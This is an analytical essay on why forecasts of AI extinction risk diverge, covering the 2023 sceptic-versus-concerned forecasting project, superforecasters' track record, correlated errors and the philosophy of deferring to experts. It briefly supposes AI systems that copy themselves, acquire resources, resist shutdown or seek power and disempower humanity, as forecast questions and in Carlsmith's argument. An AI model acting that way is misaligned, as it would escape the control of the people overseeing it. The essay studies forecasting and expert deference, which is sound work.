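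Eleven people recommended largely through one funder's network have probably read much of the same material, so they aren't eleven independent sources. The organisers also wanted people who could explain the case for concern clearly, and a practised advocate may be less likely to change their mind than an ordinary member of the same community.

Low engagement was no longer much of a problem. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the people forum users most often deferred to on timelines. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the organisers asked participants to summarise each other's views.

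The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Probability of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
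| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

In percentage points, nearly all the movement was on the concerned side. In relative terms the two sides moved equally, since the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's median fell by a fifth. The concerned median went from 250 times the sceptics' median to about 170 times. At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant.

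Persuasion explains only part of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had started to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. One of the three, who went from 60% to 30%, mentioned a public statement by most of the leading figures in the field and saw it as a sign that people might agree to slow AI development. Someone who deferred to those figures might instead have become more alarmed on reading it.

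Only one of the six cited anything like new evidence, which was a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. That is about the split one would expect if the discussion hadn't pushed them in either direction.

### Understanding without agreement

In a final survey for the 2023 project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each side's account of the other's arguments largely matched what the other side had written. This makes unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI extinction a poor explanation of the gap, though Scott Alexander had suggested that many XPT participants hadn't seen them before.

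The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every last person is very hard, and that people would probably find ways to control dangerous systems. They also gave little weight to theories without real examples. The concerned participants could restate these arguments well, and the sceptics could explain why aligning AI is technically difficult, why competition might make companies careless, and why AIs with different goals might all seek power.

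The match wasn't perfect, because sceptics were far more likely than concerned participants to think one of the best arguments for concern was that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 25% doesn't need that argument. The sceptics may have restated the other side's case in a form they could accept without changing their forecasts.

Each side also criticised how the other reasoned. A sceptic with the alias Blake wrote that the concerned participants spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", inventing scenarios that would have little to do with reality. Blake was accusing them of shared deference, after weeks of arguing with them. Wesley, a concerned participant, objected that the starting probability depends on which set of past events is used, so nobody should begin with extreme confidence. Seven of the 11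 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But they compared the lists of arguments themselves, and a person can recite an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. They acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

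### Looking for a question that would settle it

The project's other task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each, they gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

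These three numbers have to fit together, because a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% thinks some event is 20% likely. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers to show how informative the better questions were. At least half the participants in each group had a question about this informative or more so. Such a question gave them 5–10% of the information they would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

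One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Sceptics would become more worried if the tests found these abilities, and concerned participants would become less worried if years of progress passed without them. Short-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI abilities, though often debated, were weak cruxes.

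Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A consistent sceptic must therefore expect to stay roughly where she is, even if she is open-minded, though an unexpected argument could still move her a long way.

The two sides may also picture different events when they answer the same question. A concerned participant who is told that an AI resisted shutdown might imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic might imagine a trivial incident that only technically met the definition. Their conditional forecasts would then differ because of the opinions the question was supposed to help explain.

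The sceptics generally said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 wasn't one of the project's 33 questions, but asking the same 11 people again would show whether real incidents persuade them after eight weeks of argument didn't.

### Loyalty, worldview or incentives

Karger and colleagues suggest that neither side of the XPT moved because participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, especially since they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Ideal reasoners who weighed the evidence patiently should have learned something from each other in four months. As support, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong.

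Honest disagreement about the distant future would produce the same pattern, though. Someone who expects AI to be manageable until it far exceeds human abilities, and disastrous afterwards, should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations by paying people for accuracy, because no prize for a correct forecast about extinction in 2100 can be paid before 2100. The 2023 project paid participants by the hour, which rewarded effort but gave them no reason to prefer an accurate forecast to a comfortable one.

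The 2023 answers fit a difference in worldview fairly well. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also trusted arguments with several steps of logic, which sceptics thought were a bad guide to the future.

Yet the two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They gave 30% and 40%, respectively, to at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and a collapse in human well-being. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as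 the main force shaping the future was 2450, about four centuries later than the concerned participants' median of 2045.

The XPT shows a similar pattern over shorter periods. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100.

The sceptics' 30% estimate for the next thousand years suggests that loyalty to a side did not produce all the answers, since loyalty should have led them to play down AI on every question. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody had a public position on the next thousand years to defend. Some sceptics also regarded their own low figures for this century as alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

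Loyalty to their side's reputation for being worried doesn't explain the concerned participants' behaviour very well either. More than half of them lowered their estimates in front of both allies and opponents, and one halved theirs.

A worldview can itself come from other people. Someone who has read the same essays as her colleagues may have learned from them to think of AI as a new species, and a forecaster may have learned from teammates to start with how slowly things usually change. Neither is deferring when she applies that way of thinking to a new question, but any error in it will affect her estimate and those of everyone else who learned it from the same source, as with Carlsmith's steps.

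### Why followers might have stayed put

A person who merely followed the people around her would have moved in the mixed groups. For superforecasters, even a slight tendency to follow should have shown up. If someone at 0.38% had given just a tenth of the weight to an expert at 3%, she would have gone to about 0.64%:

0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.64%

An expert at 3% who gave the same weight to the superforecaster would have moved only to 2.7%, a change that rounding could hide. The lack of movement is therefore evidence that neither group conformed indiscriminately, but the evidence is clearer for the superforecasters.

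The lack of movement is much weaker evidence about deference to chosen people. Followers of Yudkowsky, or of a respected superforecaster, have no reason to change their estimates when strangers disagree with them. Many participants also knew before they joined that the other side existed and roughly what it believed. Anyone who had already taken this into account had no further adjustment to make when they met its members, so their estimate would stay the same even if it depended heavily on other people's.

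The 2023 project contains more direct evidence of selective deference. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants expected to change their estimates if their colleagues did, even though they had barely changed them after arguing with the other group.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. They also mention that people may adjust their views to match those of their social or intellectual peers, and they leave separating the two explanations to future work. Even if the first explanation is right, a participant who updated on learning that her peers had changed their views, before hearing why, would be deferring to them.

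## Whether superforecasters share a sceptical group identity

Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project were superforecasters, and so were many of the peers whose opinions could have influenced them. Some superforecasters have worked together since the early 2010s. They share a title, a way of working and a company that sells their forecasts. If ties like these cast doubt on the concerned experts' agreement, they should cast the same doubt on the superforecasters' low extinction estimates.

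### How the group formed

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments. Thousands of people took part through the Good Judgment Project, answering questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) report in *Bias, Information, Noise* that each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and invited them to work together the next year. Project staff also trained some forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several predictions and watch for errors such as overconfidence.

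The group later became a business, Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and companies. Open Philanthropy paid the company $231,000 for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on AI risk.

Nobody needed an opinion about AI to become a superforecaster, whereas many people join the AI risk field because they are already worried. But choosing people for accuracy can also favour those who expect things to stay as they are, and the tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed did so. The status quo changed in only about 19% of cases in their data. Accuracy can be measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who ignored the news and always gave change a 19% chance would have scored about 0.15, while someone who always said 40% would have scored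 about 0.20.

But it rewarded much more than that. A month before questions closed, the superforecasters' score was 0.08, about half what the 19% rule would have scored.

### What training and teams did to accuracy

Satopää and colleagues explain forecasting errors in terms of bias, information and noise. Someone predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads should say 25% if she has no information. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects information. If she wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36%, which is bias. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, her answer also varies between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise.

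They estimated all three for untrained people working alone and for superforecasters, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 means none) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 means complete) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 means none) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, a third from lower bias and the rest from better information. Satopää and colleagues concluded that superforecasters succeeded more through discipline than through unusually perceptive reading of the news.

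Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so this comparison can't separate their talent from the effects of working together. But the project also tested teamwork on ordinary forecasters, randomly assigning some to teams and others to work alone. Those in teams had less bias, less noise and more information. Project staff had warned them about groupthink and told them to question one another's forecasts. This kind of discussion made people more accurate, at least on questions whose answers later became known.

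Training helped people who worked alone almost entirely by reducing noise. Less noise makes each forecaster more accurate, but the group's average can become less accurate if its members also come to make the same mistake. Say the best possible estimate of some risk is 20%, and five untrained people answer 2%, 8%, 20%, 32% and 38%. They are wrong by 12 points on average, but their errors cancel and the group's average is 20%. Five people who have all learned the same overly cautious method might answer 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. They are wrong by only 10 points on average, but the group's average is now 10%.

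Averaging the five cautious answers does little to correct a bias they all share. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. The 2021 study also warned that reducing noise could make forecasters interpret evidence too uniformly.

The superforecasters had almost no bias in the tournament, but that is an average over 140 questions on subjects as different as bond yields and Ebola. A group whose forecasts are too low on one subject and too high on another can appear unbiased overall. The questions were also open for no more than 180 days, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

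### Signs of a shared outlook

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls discussion and updating essential to its method and describes resisting overreaction to prominent news as "a discipline". Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets swung towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A forecaster with this habit would probably not have changed their estimate much when Hubinger's figure made headlines in September 2026, which would be sensible, since a headline isn't evidence of danger. But the same habit could make the whole group slow to notice a real change in a trend.

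Some XPT team summaries expressed distrust of specialists. One said that AI experts had usually been too optimistic about progress and that their predictions "should be taken with a grain of salt, as should all expert forecasts". Another reported that two participants argued against giving much weight to Yudkowsky because he was extremely confident and had been wrong before. If many superforecasters had learned to discount specialists this way, they would have made the same error wherever the specialists were right.

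The summaries don't show how many people held these views, because each team recorded arguments on both sides and the mixed teams included experts. Superforecasters are also not alone in distrusting Yudkowsky's predictions, since Garfinkel made much the same case on the EA Forum.

Status may have mattered too. Satopää and colleagues suggest that team members made more cautious predictions because an extreme forecast that turned out wrong could lower their standing. Nobody has measured how often this concern keeps a superforecaster from giving a high estimate of AI extinction.

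The competition could also push forecasts towards zero. In roughly the last ten days before a question closed, superforecasters' average probability of change fell below the actual frequency, and for a short time they were more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying too hard to finish first. A forecaster who believes an event is 5% likely but says 0.5% gets a slightly better score 95% of the time and a worse one when the event happens. On average she loses by it:

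Honest forecast: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

Exaggerated forecast: 0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.995² ≈ 0.0495

In a single tournament, though, she may well win this way. If the habit carried over to extinction estimates, it would make them too low. That is speculation, because the bias appeared only shortly before questions closed, when the answer was usually almost certain.

### Reasons to doubt a single sceptical identity

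Individual scoring gave superforecasters a reason to disagree with their teams. If teammates say 10% and one member says 40%, her expected score is better than theirs whenever the true probability is above 25%. Someone who repeatedly dissented and turned out to be right would rise in the rankings, whereas in a community without scores she might only become known as difficult.

That protection doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction by 2100, for which the XPT instead rewarded people for predicting each other's answers. Among both superforecasters and experts, those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. For the superforecasters, this might suggest that those who knew the group best were also its most sceptical members, but loyalty to the superforecasters can't explain the experts' answers.

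The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were not sceptical about everything related to AI. They answered his six questions alone, then discussed them as a team. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary AI becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
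| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three steps. Their answers multiply to a 42% chance that people will have both the means and the motive to deploy AI that is very hard to make safe, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were more sceptical only on the last three steps, where their figures multiply to 0.5% and his to about 25%. They put the overall risk at 1%, compared with his original 5%.

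A group that simply dismissed AI as hype would not have answered this way. These superforecasters doubted that dangerous AI would go on to defeat humanity. They may have learned from following world politics that governments and companies usually respond before a crisis becomes a catastrophe, or they may have assumed too quickly that the worst won't happen. The last step also depends partly on values, because someone can expect AIs to take control and not regard that as a catastrophe.

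Superforecasters' views on timing vary as well. In a survey after the XPT, they gave a median probability of 13% that AI able to fully replace human labour, or to transform the world as much, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 40% for AGI by the same year. The difference shows that superforecasters have no fixed group answer, but not how much anyone changed their mind, because different people took part and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

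Superforecasters have also been fairly willing to predict that AI will outperform them. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those forecasts by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. If superforecasters were mainly protecting their status, they would probably have given a later date.

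Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish". Many of them had expected an early AI win partly because they thought the test favoured AI, for example by including many questions about weather, sports and financial data. They could therefore predict the win without being very impressed by it.

Later in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment disputed this finding because the comparison used old forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and done little updating. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and could lose business if customers think AI is just as good. The superforecasters who answered the survey had been more willing than the company to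 predict such a result.

### A shared miss on AI progress

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the two groups' forecasts on three tests of language models. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved.

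| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. If the four results were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the experts' and the superforecasters' probabilities. The experts' view of AI progress would then come out ahead by a factor of about 65:

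(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

But the four results aren't independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models raised scores on all of these tests. If the results amount to a single surprise, the factor is only about 2 to 4.

The superforecasters did better than the experts on some other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts more so. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters were also closer on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed higher than either group expected.

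In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. A general expectation that technology advances slowly would explain both results, without any particular hostility to claims about AI. Superforecasters could have learned that expectation from one another, or from years of forecasting questions on which the status quo usually held.

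The pattern has continued since the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

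Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd also often underestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

Todd belongs to the community that has warned most about rapid AI progress, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own misses, and the institute's earlier results support the same conclusion. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. So far, sceptical forecasts of what AI would be able to do have been much less accurate than sceptical forecasts of how quickly it would change the economy.

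### What the miss says about deference and extinction

Forecasters can make correlated errors, all missing in the same direction, without influencing each other. Todd attributes his own misses partly to the fact that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster AI progress would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the fast and slow trends, and progress then stayed on the fast one. Thousands of forecasters could have separately made the same compromise and all been too low.

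The error was also far too widespread for a superforecaster identity to have caused all of it. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous and carry million-dollar prizes, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Group identity might explain why the superforecasters' errors were larger than the experts', but so might their knowing less about the technology. Comparing superforecasters who work in teams with equally accurate people who have always worked alone would help separate these two explanations.

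Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress do not imply that they underestimated extinction risk by the same factor. The survey after the XPT asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

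(The first row differs from the XPT's main results because it covers only participants who answered the later survey.)

Superforecasters who now expect AGI much sooner should therefore raise their estimates, perhaps to several times their earlier level. But even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived, and an AI winning an Olympiad medal doesn't resolve that.

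### Skilled forecasters with higher estimates

Another way to test for a group identity is to find people with similar forecasting skill but different social ties. The forecasting group Samotsvety roughly fits this description. On its website, it quotes Scott Alexander as saying that it won the CSET-Foretell competition with a relative score "around twice as good as the next-best team". Its *Team achievements* lists at least two members who are also Good Judgment superforecasters. The group has ties to effective altruism, and the FTX Foundation, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, asked it for forecasts about AI.

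Samotsvety (2022) published a 25% probability that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before AI of the kind Carlsmith described. The estimate came out on 9 September 2022, while the XPT was still running, so later AI news can't explain why it is so much higher than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%.

Some of the difference arises because Samotsvety estimated the risk of a takeover, which people could survive, while the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction. If a takeover led to extinction a quarter of the time, Samotsvety's figure would imply an extinction risk of about 6%, still roughly 16 times the superforecasters' median.

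Carlsmith's report allows a closer comparison. When members of Samotsvety discussed it, almost all gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. The first five answers from Good Judgment's reviewers multiply to about 0.5% for roughly the same event:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

Two groups of skilled forecasters considered the same report and deadline, but their estimates differed at least tenfold. Multiplying a group's medians can understate its members' overall estimates, and the reviewers' direct estimate of existential catastrophe was 1%, though most of the gap remains. Being good at short-run forecasting evidently doesn't by itself lead people to very low estimates of AI risk.

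Samotsvety's figures aren't necessarily better. Only 13 people contributed to the 25% estimate, and they had chosen to join a group interested in questions that matter to effective altruists. They also discussed AI risk together, so their estimates may amount to far fewer than 13 separate judgments. They may have known more about AI than most superforecasters, but the group's competition record doesn't show that.

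The member who collected the forecasts had expected "tons of skepticism" about Carlsmith's argument and was surprised to find so little. This is weak evidence that the forecasters hadn't settled on a group opinion, because someone that close to the group would probably have known if members were openly steering one another towards a high figure. They could still have been influenced by reading the same essays.

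People who belong to both groups are best placed to clarify the comparison. If they were already worried about AI when they became superforecasters, they didn't need to be sceptical to earn the title, and Samotsvety may simply have attracted them. If their estimates rose after they joined Samotsvety, it would help to know whether they had met new arguments there or had come to trust new colleagues.

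## How much weight agreement deserves when sources are shared

Samotsvety's 13 forecasters discussed AI risk together, so an outsider should count them as fewer than 13 independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Statisticians can calculate that number if they know how much the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

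### The effective number of judges

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The average of all *n* estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 59 leaders who answered the 2026 summit survey, a correlation of 0.1 gives

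59 / (1 + 58 × 0.1) ≈ 9

and a correlation of 0.5 gives

59 / (1 + 58 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Inviting more people would hardly help, because a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges, which is ten in the first case and two in the second. This result seemed odd, so a later paper, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), set out to explain the intuition behind it. Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors they share.

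The discount reduces how much to trust the group's average but doesn't change the average itself. Suppose each leader's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average of all 59 would typically be off by less than 3 points. If the 59 together are only as informative as nine independent judges, it would be off by about 7, and if only as informative as two, by about 14. The summit's average is 34% in all three cases, and the truth could be higher or lower.

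How a reader should revise her estimate depends on where she started. Suppose she counts herself as one more independent judge and weights all the judges equally. If she starts at 5%, she ends up at 33.5% when she treats the leaders as 59 judges and at about 24% when she treats them as two. If she starts at 60%, she ends up at about 34% with 59 judges and 43% with two. Counting the leaders as two judges instead of 59 lowers the first final estimate and raises the second because it keeps each one closer to the reader's starting view.

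### A correlation nobody can measure

Calculating ρ requires knowing people's errors on many questions, and so knowing the answers. Nobody knows the answer for extinction by 2100. The spread of estimates can't replace this information, because it doesn't show how far the estimates are from the truth. Estimates of 15%, 25% and 35% have the same spread whether the truth is 25%, in which case their errors cancel out, or 1%, in which case all three are far too high.

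Researchers could estimate ρ from the short-run questions that have already resolved. But that estimate might not apply to extinction forecasts, because someone can misjudge next year's benchmark scores and the risk of extinction for quite different reasons. An error in ρ matters because *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

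Errors can also be correlated among people who have never met. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of this may reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more easily persuaded that AI could kill everyone. Nobody has tested this suggestion, but if it is right, a map of who knows whom would not show an important source of correlated error.

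The formula also applies to superforecasters. The 88 who answered the XPT's question about AI extinction are equivalent to about nine independent judges if ρ is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. These figures are almost the same as for the 59 leaders because group size hardly matters once errors are correlated.

This is awkward for anyone who cites shared deference as a reason to side with the superforecasters. An outsider could combine the XPT's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, weighting each by the number of judges she thinks it represents.

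| How she counts | AI experts | Superforecasters | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts | 29 | 88 | 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.5 in both groups | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.7% |
| ρ = 0.5 for experts, 0.1 for superforecasters | 1.9 | 9.1 | 0.8% |
| ρ = 0.1 for experts, 0.5 for superforecasters | 7.6 | 2.0 | 2.5% |

Discounting both groups equally raises the combined estimate, because the superforecasters lose the advantage of their greater numbers. Getting an estimate below the one from a simple head count requires assuming that the experts are considerably more dependent on one another than the superforecasters are. The calculation is rough because it treats medians as averages and everyone as equally accurate, and it assumes that the two groups share no errors, although both underestimated AI progress.

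### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which one person believes something only because another does. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. A newcomer who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing from the followers' opinions, however many followers there are.

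Goldman's argument for this uses likelihood ratios. Suppose a respected researcher, Xenia, believes that the risk from AI is serious, and a colleague, Yusuf, agrees with her. Once we know Xenia's view, Yusuf's agreement should multiply the odds by

(chance he agrees with her if she is right) / (chance he agrees with her if she is wrong)

A blind follower agrees every time, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio is also 1 if Yusuf agrees with Xenia 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If Yusuf checks her reasoning, and so agrees 90% of the time when she is right but only 60% when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5.

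Yusuf can therefore add evidence even if he got the whole case for concern from Xenia, as long as he might have caught a mistake in it. Goldman gives the example of someone who listens to another expert's reasons, thinks of objections that the expert hadn't considered, and finds that the objections fail.

Goldman also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that a newcomer may assume experts are independent until she learns otherwise. He replied that people in the same field very commonly take views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person. On his account, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He thinks, for example, that creationists would not deserve more trust than evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

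Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecast may know nothing about weather but be good at telling which forecasters to trust. Their agreement is then evidence that she is reliable. Likewise, someone who defers to Ajeya Cotra on timelines could be good at judging forecasters even if they are poor at forecasting AI themselves.

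Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. She distinguished parroting from autonomous dependence, in which a person relies entirely on a source but has assessed its reliability and watches for signs that the claim is wrong. Lackey agreed that someone who parrots a source adds nothing, but she thought an autonomous follower does add something, because he would have stopped following if the source had looked untrustworthy.

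In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett accepts many of Lackey's examples but explains them differently. He asks whether an observer could have predicted the second person's opinion from the first's. Suppose Beth answers a yes-or-no exam question and is right 90% of the time. If Chad always copies her, his answer is predictable and the chance that they are right stays at 90%. If he first checks her answer and catches half of her mistakes without introducing any of his own, the chance rises to about 95% when they agree. If he works alone and is as accurate as Beth, their agreement raises it to about 99%.

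Barnett says that if Chad has instead vetted Beth and found her reliable, the evidence is his good opinion of her. Once we know that opinion, his copying her exam answer adds no further evidence. This seems right, and it applies to AI risk. Fifty people who follow Cotra after examining her work provide some evidence that the work is good. If they chose her because everyone else trusted her, their trust was predictable, and the fifty endorsements are worth little more than one.

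Barnett's account also covers people who have never influenced each other. In his example, millions of people judge a chick's sex by the way it struts, and one person judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say male and the one says female, an observer should be undecided, because the millions were bound to agree. Superforecasters who separately start from the same historical frequency of extinction are in a similar position, and so are people who use Carlsmith's six steps. Unlike the millions in Barnett's example, though, they aren't bound to agree, because they still choose their own inputs and adjustments.

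An expert's estimate can be reliable, and hard to predict from any one colleague's estimate, yet add nothing to what those colleagues have already said. Barnett describes a student who asks three friends a question and gives the majority's answer. She may be right more often than any of them, but anyone who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. Similarly, a superforecaster who reports her team's median, or a researcher who averages the leading estimates, may give the best available estimate without being a new source.

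Outsiders could avoid some of these problems by asking experts for what p(doom) discussions call independent impressions, which set aside the views of other experts. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, compares this to asking a doctor for a second opinion. The doctor may privately give weight to the first doctor's diagnosis, but the patient wants to know what she makes of the symptoms and test results. Dellsén argues that agreement among experts who answer this way is more reliable, other things being equal. Independence doesn't make experts accurate, though, since people who guess at random are also independent.

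### Asking people to predict each other's answers

Some researchers have tried to correct for shared information without knowing who influenced whom, by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of what others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% of people say yes, and on average people predict that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes, ten points more than the predicted 25%, so the method selects "no". It works here because people who know the capital also know that many others will get it wrong, whereas those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Sebastian Seung told PsyPost that the method is democratic because it requires no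 assumption about who has the special knowledge.

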